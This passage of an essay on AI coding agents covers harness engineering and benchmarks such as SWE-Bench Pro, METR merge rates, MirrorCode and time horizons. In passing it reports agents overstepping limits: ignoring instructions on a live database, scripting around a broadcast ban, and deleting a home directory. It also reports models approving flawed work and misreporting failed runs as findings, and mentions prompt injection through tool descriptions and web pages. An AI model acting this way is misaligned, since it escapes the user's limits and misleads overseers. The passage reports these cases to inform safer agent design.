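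The argument that people will move up to harder decisions also has a gap, because it assumes that people will keep making the hardest decisions better than models do. Growing complexity guarantees that there will be more decisions, but not that people should make them. If models became better at the hardest decisions too, a firm that insisted on human judgment would be at a disadvantage.

Authority and liability are different, because a model doesn't acquire either by improving. The money still belongs to the retailer, and the supplier will sue the retailer, not the agent. This part of the argument holds at any level of capability, but it protects much less work than the sandwich suggests, because a person can stay in charge of a layer even if most of the hours people spend on it disappear. A finance manager can approve a $500 payment in a minute. Engineers spend hours checking a release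 mainly because it may well contain mistakes. If mistakes became rare enough, the accountable person could sign after reading a one-page report, much as executives already sign accounts that other people prepared.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that law and professional norms can require more than a signature. For example, a regulator could require that a qualified engineer understand any change to medical software. Such rules would keep substantial human work in the bottom layer whatever models can do, but only where governments or professions adopt them. Firms will have a reason to resist because checking costs money.

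Narayanan seems to accept that much of this is open. He has proposed that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks and running without supervision. A reply on the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, evidently by him, calls this "ultimately an empirical claim" and says that either much better reliability or something like AI insurance could remove the limit. Another commenter answered that their company had just begun to insure AI agents in executive roles against errors and omissions. If firms can buy such insurance cheaply, liability will be less of a reason to keep engineers checking releases. But insurers can afford to sell it cheaply only if the agents seldom make expensive mistakes.

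## The view that value moves from the model to the harness

How often agents make expensive mistakes depends partly on the model, but many engineers now think it depends at least as much on the harness around the model. They often summarize this as "agent = model + harness," the definition that Vivek Trivedy builds on in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026). Trivedy works at LangChain, which sells tools for building harnesses.

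The equation is only a definition, but people draw an economic conclusion from it. Any firm can rent a leading model, and when a better one comes out, every firm can rent that too. So the model can't explain for long why one firm gets good software from its agents and another gets a mess. Firms differ in whether their agents can run the tests, whether anyone has written down how the billing code is organized, and whether a faulty change can reach customers. On this view, skill matters most in the harness, so the profit will go there. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, even says that a decent model in a great harness outperforms a great model in a bad one.

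### Where the term came from

The phrase "harness engineering" spread in February 2026. On 5 February, Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of a terminal program called Ghostty, described how he had learned to work with agents in *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026). Whenever an agent makes a mistake, he takes the time to build something that stops it from repeating it. He didn't know of an accepted name for this habit, so he called it harness engineering.

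When an agent makes a simple mistake, such as running the wrong command, Hashimoto adds a line to the project's AGENTS.md file. Every line in Ghostty's file is based on something an agent did wrong, and he reports that the file almost completely fixed those problems. For other mistakes he writes small programs, such as a script that takes screenshots so the agent can check its work. He says he doesn't work for, invest in or advise any AI company.

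Six days later, OpenAI published Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), an account of a large program that agents had written entirely. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, responded with *Harness Engineering* (2026) on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. She noticed that OpenAI's text used the word "harness" only once and suspected that the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. In April she published a fuller article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026).

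Later writers disagree about whom to credit. Osmani credits Trivedy, while CodeWisdom's *Awe and Harness* (2026), by a software researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, credits OpenAI. Hashimoto's post is earlier than either. CodeWisdom also argues that the practice is mostly old software engineering under a new name. For example, careful prompting is much like writing requirements, and giving an agent project documents is a form of knowledge management.

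### The parts of a harness

Trivedy works out what a harness needs from what a model can't do. A model can't run code, keep anything from one session to the next, or look up events since its training. Some parts of the harness supply these abilities, and others guard against known failures. Böckeler separates the inner harness, which the agent's maker builds in, from the outer harness, which each firm adds for its own code.

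| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The project's rules, in a file such as AGENTS.md | Text at the start of each session | Repeating mistakes that people have already corrected |
| Tools | The model's request to search, open a page or run a command | The result, as text or an image | Guessing what a file contains or what a program does |
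| Context selection and trimming | The full record of the session | A shorter record, with the rest saved in files | Losing track as the context window fills |
| Sandbox and permissions | A command the agent is about to run | Its result, a refusal or a request for approval | Deleting live data or leaking passwords |
| Tests and linters | Changed code | A pass, or an error message for the model | Merging code that breaks a known rule |
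| Reviewing agents | The change and the criteria for judging it | A list of faults | Accepting half-finished work |
| Memory | Notes from one session | The same notes in later sessions | Starting from nothing each time |
| Parallel agents | A large task, split into pieces | Several results to combine | Running out of time or context on one long job |

A linter is a program that checks code against rules without running it. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a bad command can damage only a copy.

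More instructions and tools aren't always better, because both take up context. Osmani says ten focused tools work better than fifty overlapping ones, since the harness includes every tool's description in each request. The descriptions are also a security risk, because a malicious one can contain instructions that redirect the agent.

Trimming matters because models tend to get worse at a task as the context window fills. In compaction, the harness replaces the older part of the record with a summary. It might also cut a long log down to its beginning and end, and save the full log to a file. A more drastic method is a reset, in which a fresh session starts from a written handover. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work prematurely as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fully stop this, but resets did. But after a reset, the new session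 lacks anything the handover leaves out.

Permissions are most reliable when they don't depend on the model following instructions. In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, leehanchung (2026) endorses setting read-only access in a tool's configuration, not in the prompt. Read-only access would have protected Jason Lemkin's live database even though the agent ignored his instructions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* applies the same idea to credentials. The service connects the sandbox to a code repository without giving the agent the access key. If the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, there is no key in the sandbox to steal.

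Reviewing agents exist because models tend to praise their own work. Anthropic's engineers found it easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make an agent critical of its own output. Claude was still a poor tester at first. It found real faults, rated them as minor and approved the work anyway, so an engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and correcting its prompt. Later, when agents built a music production program in about four hours for $124, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

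Running agents in parallel can multiply mistakes as easily as output. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 people who build agents for software engineering. One interviewee described an agent that launched several thousand others, which overflowed their context windows, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

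### Instructions before the work and checks after it

Böckeler sorts the outer harness into guides and sensors. Guides, such as an instruction file, steer the agent before it acts. Sensors, such as tests, check the result so the agent can correct it. An agent with only sensors keeps making and fixing the same mistakes, and if it has only guides, nobody finds out whether the guidance worked.

Sensors matter on long tasks because errors compound. McAteer (2026) points out in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. If checks let the same model find and fix four out of five errors as they occur, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task succeeds 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time.

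Both guides and sensors can use ordinary programs or a language model. Ordinary programs are fast and cheap to run, and they usually give the same result every time. A language model can assess qualities that are hard to define exactly, such as whether a solution is too complicated, but it costs more to run and its results may vary.

Suppose the company with the billing bug has an architectural rule that its web pages never read prices from the database. They must get the amount from the billing code, so that the upgrade formula exists in only one place. An engineer asks an agent to show customers the cost of an upgrade before they click. The agent reads both prices from the database and repeats the formula on the page. The page works, but the formula now exists in two places. If somebody later corrects only one copy for yearly plans, customers will see one price and pay another. The engineer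 fixes the page, and a week later an agent in a new session makes the same mistake elsewhere.

The engineer's first remedy is a line in AGENTS.md:

> Code in `pages/` must not import from `database/`. Get amounts from `billing/`.

The second is a check that the harness runs after every edit and again before a merge:

```
for each file in pages/:
    if the file imports anything from database/:
        stop the merge and report:
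        "Pages may not read the database directly.
         Call billing.amount_due() instead."
```

The written instruction is one line among many, and an old page that breaks the rule may lead the agent to break it too. If agents follow the instruction in 95% of relevant changes, 200 such changes will leave 10 violations. Lopopolo reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, copies patterns already in the code, even bad ones, so each violation makes another more likely.

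The check is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model giving the instruction enough weight. It examines every page and blocks the merge until the forbidden import is gone. Its message also reaches the model when the agent has to fix the problem, and includes the remedy. OpenAI's team writes its linter messages this way, and turns a rule into code when documentation alone doesn't work. The written instruction is still worth keeping because it can prevent a failed attempt.

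Even a check catches only what its author thought to describe. The agent could copy the prices into a settings file and read them from there, or weaken the check if allowed to edit it. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a ban on broadcasting messages. The study also surveyed 80 builders, and about 81% rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, through restricted access, sandboxes and human approval.

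A rule about which files a page may import is also one of the easier things to check. It is much harder to check whether the software does what people need, a problem Böckeler calls "the elephant in the room." Many teams that give agents a lot of freedom write a specification, have AI generate the tests, and check that the tests pass. Böckeler thinks this puts too much faith in the generated tests. In the billing example, such tests would have missed the problem with yearly plans.

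Old systems are harder still because they often lack the clear internal boundaries that make such checks possible, so Böckeler says the harness is "most needed where it is hardest to build." Tests can also run too slowly to give an agent useful feedback after every edit. CodeWisdom mentions a company whose full test suite takes a week to run.

### OpenAI's million lines

The best-known harness engineering project began in late August 2025, when three OpenAI engineers started with an empty repository and a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Codex wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. Five months later, Lopopolo reported about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Output rose further as the team grew to seven. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, and the team estimated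 that building it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

The million lines came in 1,500 pull requests of about 670 lines each, and each engineer averaged more than 2,300 lines per day. Nobody can review that much code carefully. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing.

Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. When it failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build that. They let Codex start a separate copy of the application for each change and operate it through a browser, so it could reproduce a bug and confirm the fix. They also gave it access to logs and timing data, so when it was told that the service should start within 800 milliseconds, it could test that itself.

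The engineers also had to write down much of what they knew. They began with one enormous instruction file, but it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with about 100 lines that directed the agent to a folder of design documents, plans and specifications. Codex couldn't see decisions that people had made in chat threads, so the engineers put those in the repository too. This is roughly putting a team's theory of its program into documents, which Naur thought nobody could do completely.

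People still set priorities, turned users' feedback into criteria for finished work, and judged the results. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop." They eventually wrote their standards into the repository and scheduled agents to look for violations and propose small repairs. Most of these repairs took less than a minute to review.

By February 2026, Codex could take a single prompt, reproduce a bug, fix it, test the fix in the running application, answer reviewers and merge the change. It called in a person only when the work required judgment. Lopopolo warned that this depended heavily on how the team had built the repository, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without putting similar work into their own.

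The project is good evidence that a small team can produce a large working program this way, but weaker evidence for the tenfold saving, because no comparison team built the product by hand. OpenAI also released stronger coding models during those five months, so the harness alone doesn't explain the rising output. Lopopolo said the team didn't know whether the program's structure would stay coherent over several years, or where human judgment helped most. In a February memo, Böckeler found nothing in the account about verifying that the product did what it should, and noted that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also questioned whether adding such a harness to an old codebase would be worth the effort.

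### The case for waiting for the next model

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, expects better models to make much of this work unnecessary. In Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026), he recalls that engineers built complicated systems that called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning. OpenAI then trained models to reason, and those systems became useless or even harmful. He predicts that the scaffolds around today's models "will also just be replaced by the reasoning models."

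Boris Cherny takes a similar view of his own product, Claude Code, which he calls "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model." *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, by ayushjj, quotes him on another podcast describing a choice between engineering work that might extend what a model can do by 10–20% and waiting for the next model. His team keeps a framed copy of "The Bitter Lesson" on the wall. In that essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat systems built on human knowledge.

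Anthropic has since removed several parts that its harnesses once needed. The resets that helped Sonnet 4.5 became "dead weight" with Opus 4.5, which no longer stopped early. With Opus 4.6, an engineer also dropped a step that had divided long projects into short stages. The biggest cut came in July 2026. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. For example, it replaced an instruction to write no comments by default with one to match the surrounding code. Older models still get the full instructions, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

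This is strong evidence that written advice to the model goes out of date quickly, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the harness. Claude Code gained tools over the same period, and its instructions for reviewing and verifying code moved into files that the agent opens when it needs them. The program is also large. In March 2026 a packaging error exposed about 512,000 lines of its source code, which TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026) took as proof that an agent needs far more than a model and a simple prompt. But the line count doesn't show how much of that code makes the model more effective.

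McAteer explains how models take over work from the harness. A company trains a model inside a harness, the model learns to do something the harness used to do for it, and engineers delete the part they no longer need. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to compact its own context. McAteer doesn't think models can take over permissions this way, because permissions can't restrict a model that controls them.

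By the same reasoning, tests that record what a particular firm wants should last. A better model may need fewer instructions on how to write a test, but somebody still has to tell it what the firm charges. Context handling is harder to classify. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees listed context compression among the parts that new models wouldn't replace, but OpenAI had already begun training a model to do it.

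Anthropic's engineers don't expect harness work to run out. As models improve, people give them harder tasks, and those tasks expose new weaknesses. Osmani agrees, citing agents that work for several days, which need a policy for what to remember. If they're right, a harness is a continuing expense, because a firm has to keep removing old parts and building new ones.

### Who benefits if the harness matters

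*The Answer to the Harness Question* (Miessler, 2026) quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wavers between three beliefs. The first is that the model does nearly everything, so less harness is better. The second is that harnesses have value of their own. The third is that a model works much better when its maker trains it together with a harness, in which case the companies that make models win.

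There is some evidence for joint training. Willison (2026) reported that an OpenAI engineer acknowledged the company trains its Codex models with their harness present. Trivedy says models trained this way can do worse with a different file-editing tool. But the harness a model was trained in isn't always the best one for it. Trivedy's team moved its agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on a benchmark by changing only the harness. Michael Bolin, who leads OpenAI's open-source Codex work, told Turing Post that the model will "dominate the experience" but that there is still plenty of room for innovation in the harness.

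Skill may also not lead to profit because competitors can copy a harness. OpenAI publishes the Codex harness's code, and Osmani observes that the leading coding agents now resemble one another more than their models do. If so, the inner harness could become a commodity too.

A firm's outer harness is harder to copy because it reflects the firm's own code and past mistakes, but this also makes it hard to sell. A check that stops one company's web pages from reading its price database is worth very little to anyone else. It helps the company that wrote it get better results from a rented model, and it gives engineers who can write such checks useful work.

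## How much of an engineer's work agents complete in tests

Researchers measure how much of an engineer's work agents can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. In 2026 the best agents passed about 80% of the tasks in one well-known coding benchmark but produced nothing useful on some open-ended work. Much of the difference comes from how completely a task defines a correct answer.

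### How a repository benchmark scores an agent

The usual coding benchmark reuses work that engineers have already done. Each task comes from a problem report or feature request in a software project and the pull request that dealt with it. The agent gets the report or request and the code as it was before the pull request, but not the engineers' solution or the tests that came with it. A grading program then runs those hidden tests on the agent's code and reruns older tests to check whether anything else broke. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, and its pass rate is the share of tasks it solves.

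For years the best-known benchmark of this kind was SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI stopped trusting it after finding design faults and contamination (models had seen some of the answers in training). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because its tasks are longer and more realistic. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. But OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro too, judged about 30% of the tasks broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

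In the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents built on Codex investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgments. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share may be higher.

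OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. If the billing bug were a benchmark task, they might look like this:

| Fault | In the billing example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The hidden test calls a function by a name that the request never mentions | A correct change fails |
| Incomplete request | The tests also require a note on the invoice, which the agent had no way to know | A correct change fails |
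| Weak tests | The only test has 15 of 30 days left, so code that always charges half the price difference passes | A wrong change passes |
| Misleading request | The request says to charge for the days already used, but the tests require the days left | An agent that follows the request fails |

So a pass rate can be too low or too high, and these errors don't simply cancel out. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests don't explain all of that, because the engineers named them as the most common problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The model probably also got some details right that its instructions left out. It may have inferred them from the surrounding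 code, guessed, or seen the original solution in training.

The improvement is harder to dismiss than the score, because the same tasks were broken eight months earlier, when the best model passed 23.3%. Unless newer models had seen far more of the answers, most of the 57-point rise reflects better coding.

### What maintainers would merge

A human reviewer might still reject a change that passes every test, because it duplicates the upgrade formula or because the code will be hard to follow later. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens.

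METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. Two came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, all projects that SWE-bench Verified draws on. They reviewed 296 changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote the changes, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the second half of 2025. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automated tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, and asked them to review it as they normally would.

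Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or even with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore reports every score as a percentage of that baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, meaning that they would approve its changes half as often as the human-written ones.

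On this adjusted scale, the models' pass rates on the automated tests averaged 24.2 percentage points above their merge rates. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores were still only about half of those from the automated tests.

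Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for turning down a change:

- It didn't fix the problem, or it had bugs of its own.
- It fixed the problem but broke other code.
- It worked, but the code was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 got few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, reviewers objected only to the quality of Opus 4's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially worse at it than Anthropic's models. Poor quality is a less serious failure for a firm, since an engineer can often tidy up working code in one more round, whereas code that passes its tests without fixing the problem may reach customers.

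METR doesn't claim that the agents lacked the ability, because it thinks better prompting could fix many of the rejected changes. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review. The maintainers also had no automatic checks to help them, and may have recognized some of the human-written changes. Other conditions favored the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and the tasks were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average.

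The 68% baseline comes from only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR didn't include that uncertainty in its results. In the worked example, that margin would put the adjusted score between 42% and 62%.

The study is good evidence that pass rates differ from merge rates, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for the models of late 2026. METR found some evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. That evidence nearly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, so it is too weak to project the trend forward.

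### Private code and unstated rules

Another drawback of open-source tasks is that models have usually trained on the projects the tasks come from. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark that avoids this by using private code licensed from companies. It has only ten tasks, but they resemble a firm's daily work more closely than those in most benchmarks.

One of them is much like the billing bug. A company's invoices are going out without tax, and the agent has to fix them before billing reopens on Monday. Some businesses on the company's platform set their own tax rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address and product type, and a few collect no tax. Some customers are exempt whatever the business does. If the tax service rejects an address, the software must report the rejection and still issue the invoice. Once an invoice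 is settled, the software must file the sale with the tax service under the right number. Invoices between European companies must also show both companies' tax registrations.

None of these rules is hard to program by itself, but an agent that gets each one right 90% of the time would get all of eight such rules right only 43% of the time. The agent also has to find out how the existing code represents businesses, exemptions and settled invoices, because none of that is in the request.

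In September 2026, Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness on every task eight times, which gives each combination 80 runs:

| Model | Harness | Runs that solved the task, out of 80 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
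| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 13 | 16.2% |

Even the best agent failed in more than three of every five runs, which suggests that agents can't yet reliably deliver changes to a business system unaided. But they are improving quickly. In the same Codex harness, OpenAI's newer model solved the task about twice as often as its older one.

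Ten tasks are too few to give a precise score. Running each task eight times shows how consistently an agent solves it, but not how the agent would do on other tasks. An agent that always solved four of the ten and never solved the rest would score 40%, but a different ten could easily have given it 20% or 60%. Specific Labs also builds tests from private code, so it benefits if people believe that public tests aren't enough. An automated check decides whether a run succeeds, so the scores don't show whether the company's own engineers would have merged the change. A run that gets nearly every tax rule right counts the same as one that gets none right, although an engineer might be able to finish the first in ten minutes.

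The order of the top two models is at least consistent with other evidence. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields from law to chip design, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

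### Rebuilding whole programs

The best evidence for the view that coding is solved comes from much larger tasks. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, tools for biologists, and interpreters, which run other programs.

The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run on any input but can't look inside. It has no internet access and must work out the structure of the new program itself. To solve the task, its version has to produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees about a third of these tests, so it can't succeed just by storing the right answers.

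Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for studying evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. The range is wide because no engineer was hired to do the job. The model took 14 hours and cost $251, which makes it about 6 to 49 times as fast as a person working 40 hours a week.

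The best attempts at gotree passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for editing dates. A customer would hardly notice the failure, but MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so gotree counts as unsolved. In this respect MirrorCode understates what agents can do.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, the highest score in the first published results, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (26 June 2026). Epoch and METR estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility (quoted in Import AI, 2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that every model still failed the most complex tasks. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

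Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since June, so the 56% result is probably out of date. Epoch AI has also made its public ranking harder. It dropped the small programs and now has agents write each remaining program in two languages, usually Go and the less common Ada. It also raised most token budgets and limited each attempt to seven days. Scores in the new ranking therefore can't be compared directly with the June result.

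MirrorCode is a favorable test for the view that coding is solved because the original program serves as the specification, as it did in the rewrite of Bun. Suppose the company with the billing bug already had a perfect billing program and wanted a copy. An agent could enter a customer on a yearly plan who upgrades with 180 days left and read off the correct charge. It would find the problem with yearly plans in seconds, even if nobody had thought of it. The company has no such program, so somebody has to decide what the customer owes.

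The benchmark also compares only the programs' output, so an agent could pass with 16,000 lines of code that no engineer would want to maintain. Because the original programs are open source, models may remember parts of them. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs the models showed no sign of remembering, and failed on some they did remember. So memory doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch says it may have helped.

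With those limits, MirrorCode is strong evidence for the modest claim that agents can write code to a clear specification. It extends that claim from a two-line fix to tasks that would take a person weeks. It provides no evidence about whether agents can decide what to build, because the test excludes that part of the job by design.

### What a time horizon measures

Pass rates on different benchmarks are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. METR tries to solve this by measuring difficulty in human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, for a skilled person, that the model would complete half the time. It has nothing to do with how long the model itself runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has three steps:

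1. METR pays experienced people to do a task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the agent on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write that curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2.

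GPT-5, from August 2025, shows how much the choice of 50% matters. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. Those two numbers give *k* ≈ 0.81, and the formula then fills in the rest:

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
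| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The 99% row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But the row shows why saying an agent can do two-hour tasks is very different from saying it can be left alone with them. A 50% success rate is enough for a firm with good tests, which will notice the failures and try again, but not for a firm that learns about failures from its customers.

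Trying again also helps less than you would expect from the 50% success rate. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a second attempt is useful only for that last group.

### Whether the tasks can still measure current models

At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought that guess was much too cautious, and reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours.

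That estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger set "nearly saturated," meaning the best models solved almost everything in it. Small choices in the analysis began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

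Long tasks take a long time to build, and models improve in the meantime. A METR researcher replying to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* said MirrorCode was one attempt to fix the shortage of long tasks. It turned out to be less similar to METR's other tasks than hoped, and models seem to have partly saturated it before it was finished.

METR published a new version of its test on 20 November 2026, with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier measurements, since going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about 11 months at that rate. The outcome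 that Cotra gave a one-in-five chance has more or less come true.

The new set of tasks can measure the best models at least roughly, which the old set can no longer do. Even METR is cautious about the new set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming more difficult to measure.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for error in METR's human times, which are themselves estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere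 from 17 to 92 hours.

Equal multiples of a model's time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement could therefore take a model from 3 minutes to 30, while the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement. This makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones, since they came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

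### A week of whose work?

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with full instructions, and the people it times have never seen the code before. An engineer who knows the billing system might fix the $50 charge in ten minutes, because they know where the formula is and what the 30 stands for. A freelancer might need two hours, mostly to find these things out. METR would count this as a two-hour task. A one-week horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer a week. They could take the team that wrote the program much less time, because the team already has what Naur calls a theory of the program.

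The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result and not only whether it passes a test. The November update therefore included some work that needs judgment, and models did much worse on it. METR asked models to design new ways of testing AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan predicts that the outer layers of software work will resist automation, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the result.

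To gauge the gap between tidy tasks and a company's real ones, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates from the chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By that measure, a model with an 80% horizon of 33 hours on the chart would manage about one hour of real work at OpenAI.

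Those ratios probably overstate the gap for ordinary software. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from other benchmark scores, and the companies' figures cover research work, which is often less clearly defined than a change to a billing system. But even a gap a third as large would reduce a work week to about half a day.

Epoch AI found the same gap when it tested models on its own employees' jobs, which include coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results in *We tried to automate Epoch* by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. They still failed every task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at ones that needed judgment.

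One of the mistakes shows why passing tests isn't enough. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Its code worked, and no ordinary test would have caught the error.

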